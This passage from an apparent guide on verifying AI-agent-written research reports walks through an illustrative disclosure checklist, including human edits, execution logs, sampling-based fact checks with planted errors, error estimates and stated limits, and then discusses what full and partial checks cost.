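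4. Human work: The editor rewrote the summary, changed two dates and restarted the agent after a crash. The attached list gives the reason for each intervention.
5. Execution record: The logs, code and result files are attached, except for one supplier's confidential price list.
6. Method of checking: Outside reviewers checked all 40 claims on which the recommendation depends and a random 40 of the other 160. We counted a claim as wrong if the evidence contradicted it. The check took 60 hours.
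7. Results: The reviewers found four wrong key claims and three in the random sample, and could not settle five others. They found 14 of 20 planted errors. Our best estimate is 23 wrong claims in the original report, with a plausible range of 10 to 50. One error, about battery life, reversed the recommendation, which we have withdrawn.
8. Limits: We have corrected the seven errors, but nobody has checked the remaining 120 claims. The report omits the cost of the grid connection. Please send corrections to the address below.

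The raw counts in the seventh item let readers redo the calculation. A reader who thinks that planted errors are too easy to find could assume a detection rate of 50% instead of 70% and get 32 wrong claims. She couldn't do this if the publisher had written only "about 89% accurate".

### The cost of a full check

A publisher may object that a full check costs too much. Experts in the DeepFact study needed 25 minutes per claim, so checking all 200 claims at that rate would take about 83 hours. The plan above covers 100 claims, including the planted errors, and takes about 42 hours plus the time for the second look, the outline and the recalculations. That may still be too much for an ordinary report, but it is a small expense for a $20 million decision.

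A random sample doesn't have to grow with the length of the document. If the rest of the report had 1,600 claims instead of 160, three errors among 40 random claims would imply an error rate between about 2% and 20%, compared with 2.5% to 18% for the shorter report. But a longer document may have more key claims, and those still need individual checks.

A publisher with only ten hours could have an expert check about 24 claims, starting with those that would change the conclusion if wrong. A fact-checking program that costs about a dollar per claim could check the rest. The publisher can measure how often the program catches planted errors and how often it flags claims known to be correct, then correct its results in the same way as those of human reviewers.

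If little depends on a document, even this smaller check may not be worth doing. The publisher can then fill in the first five items, which take very little time, and write "not checked" under the sixth.
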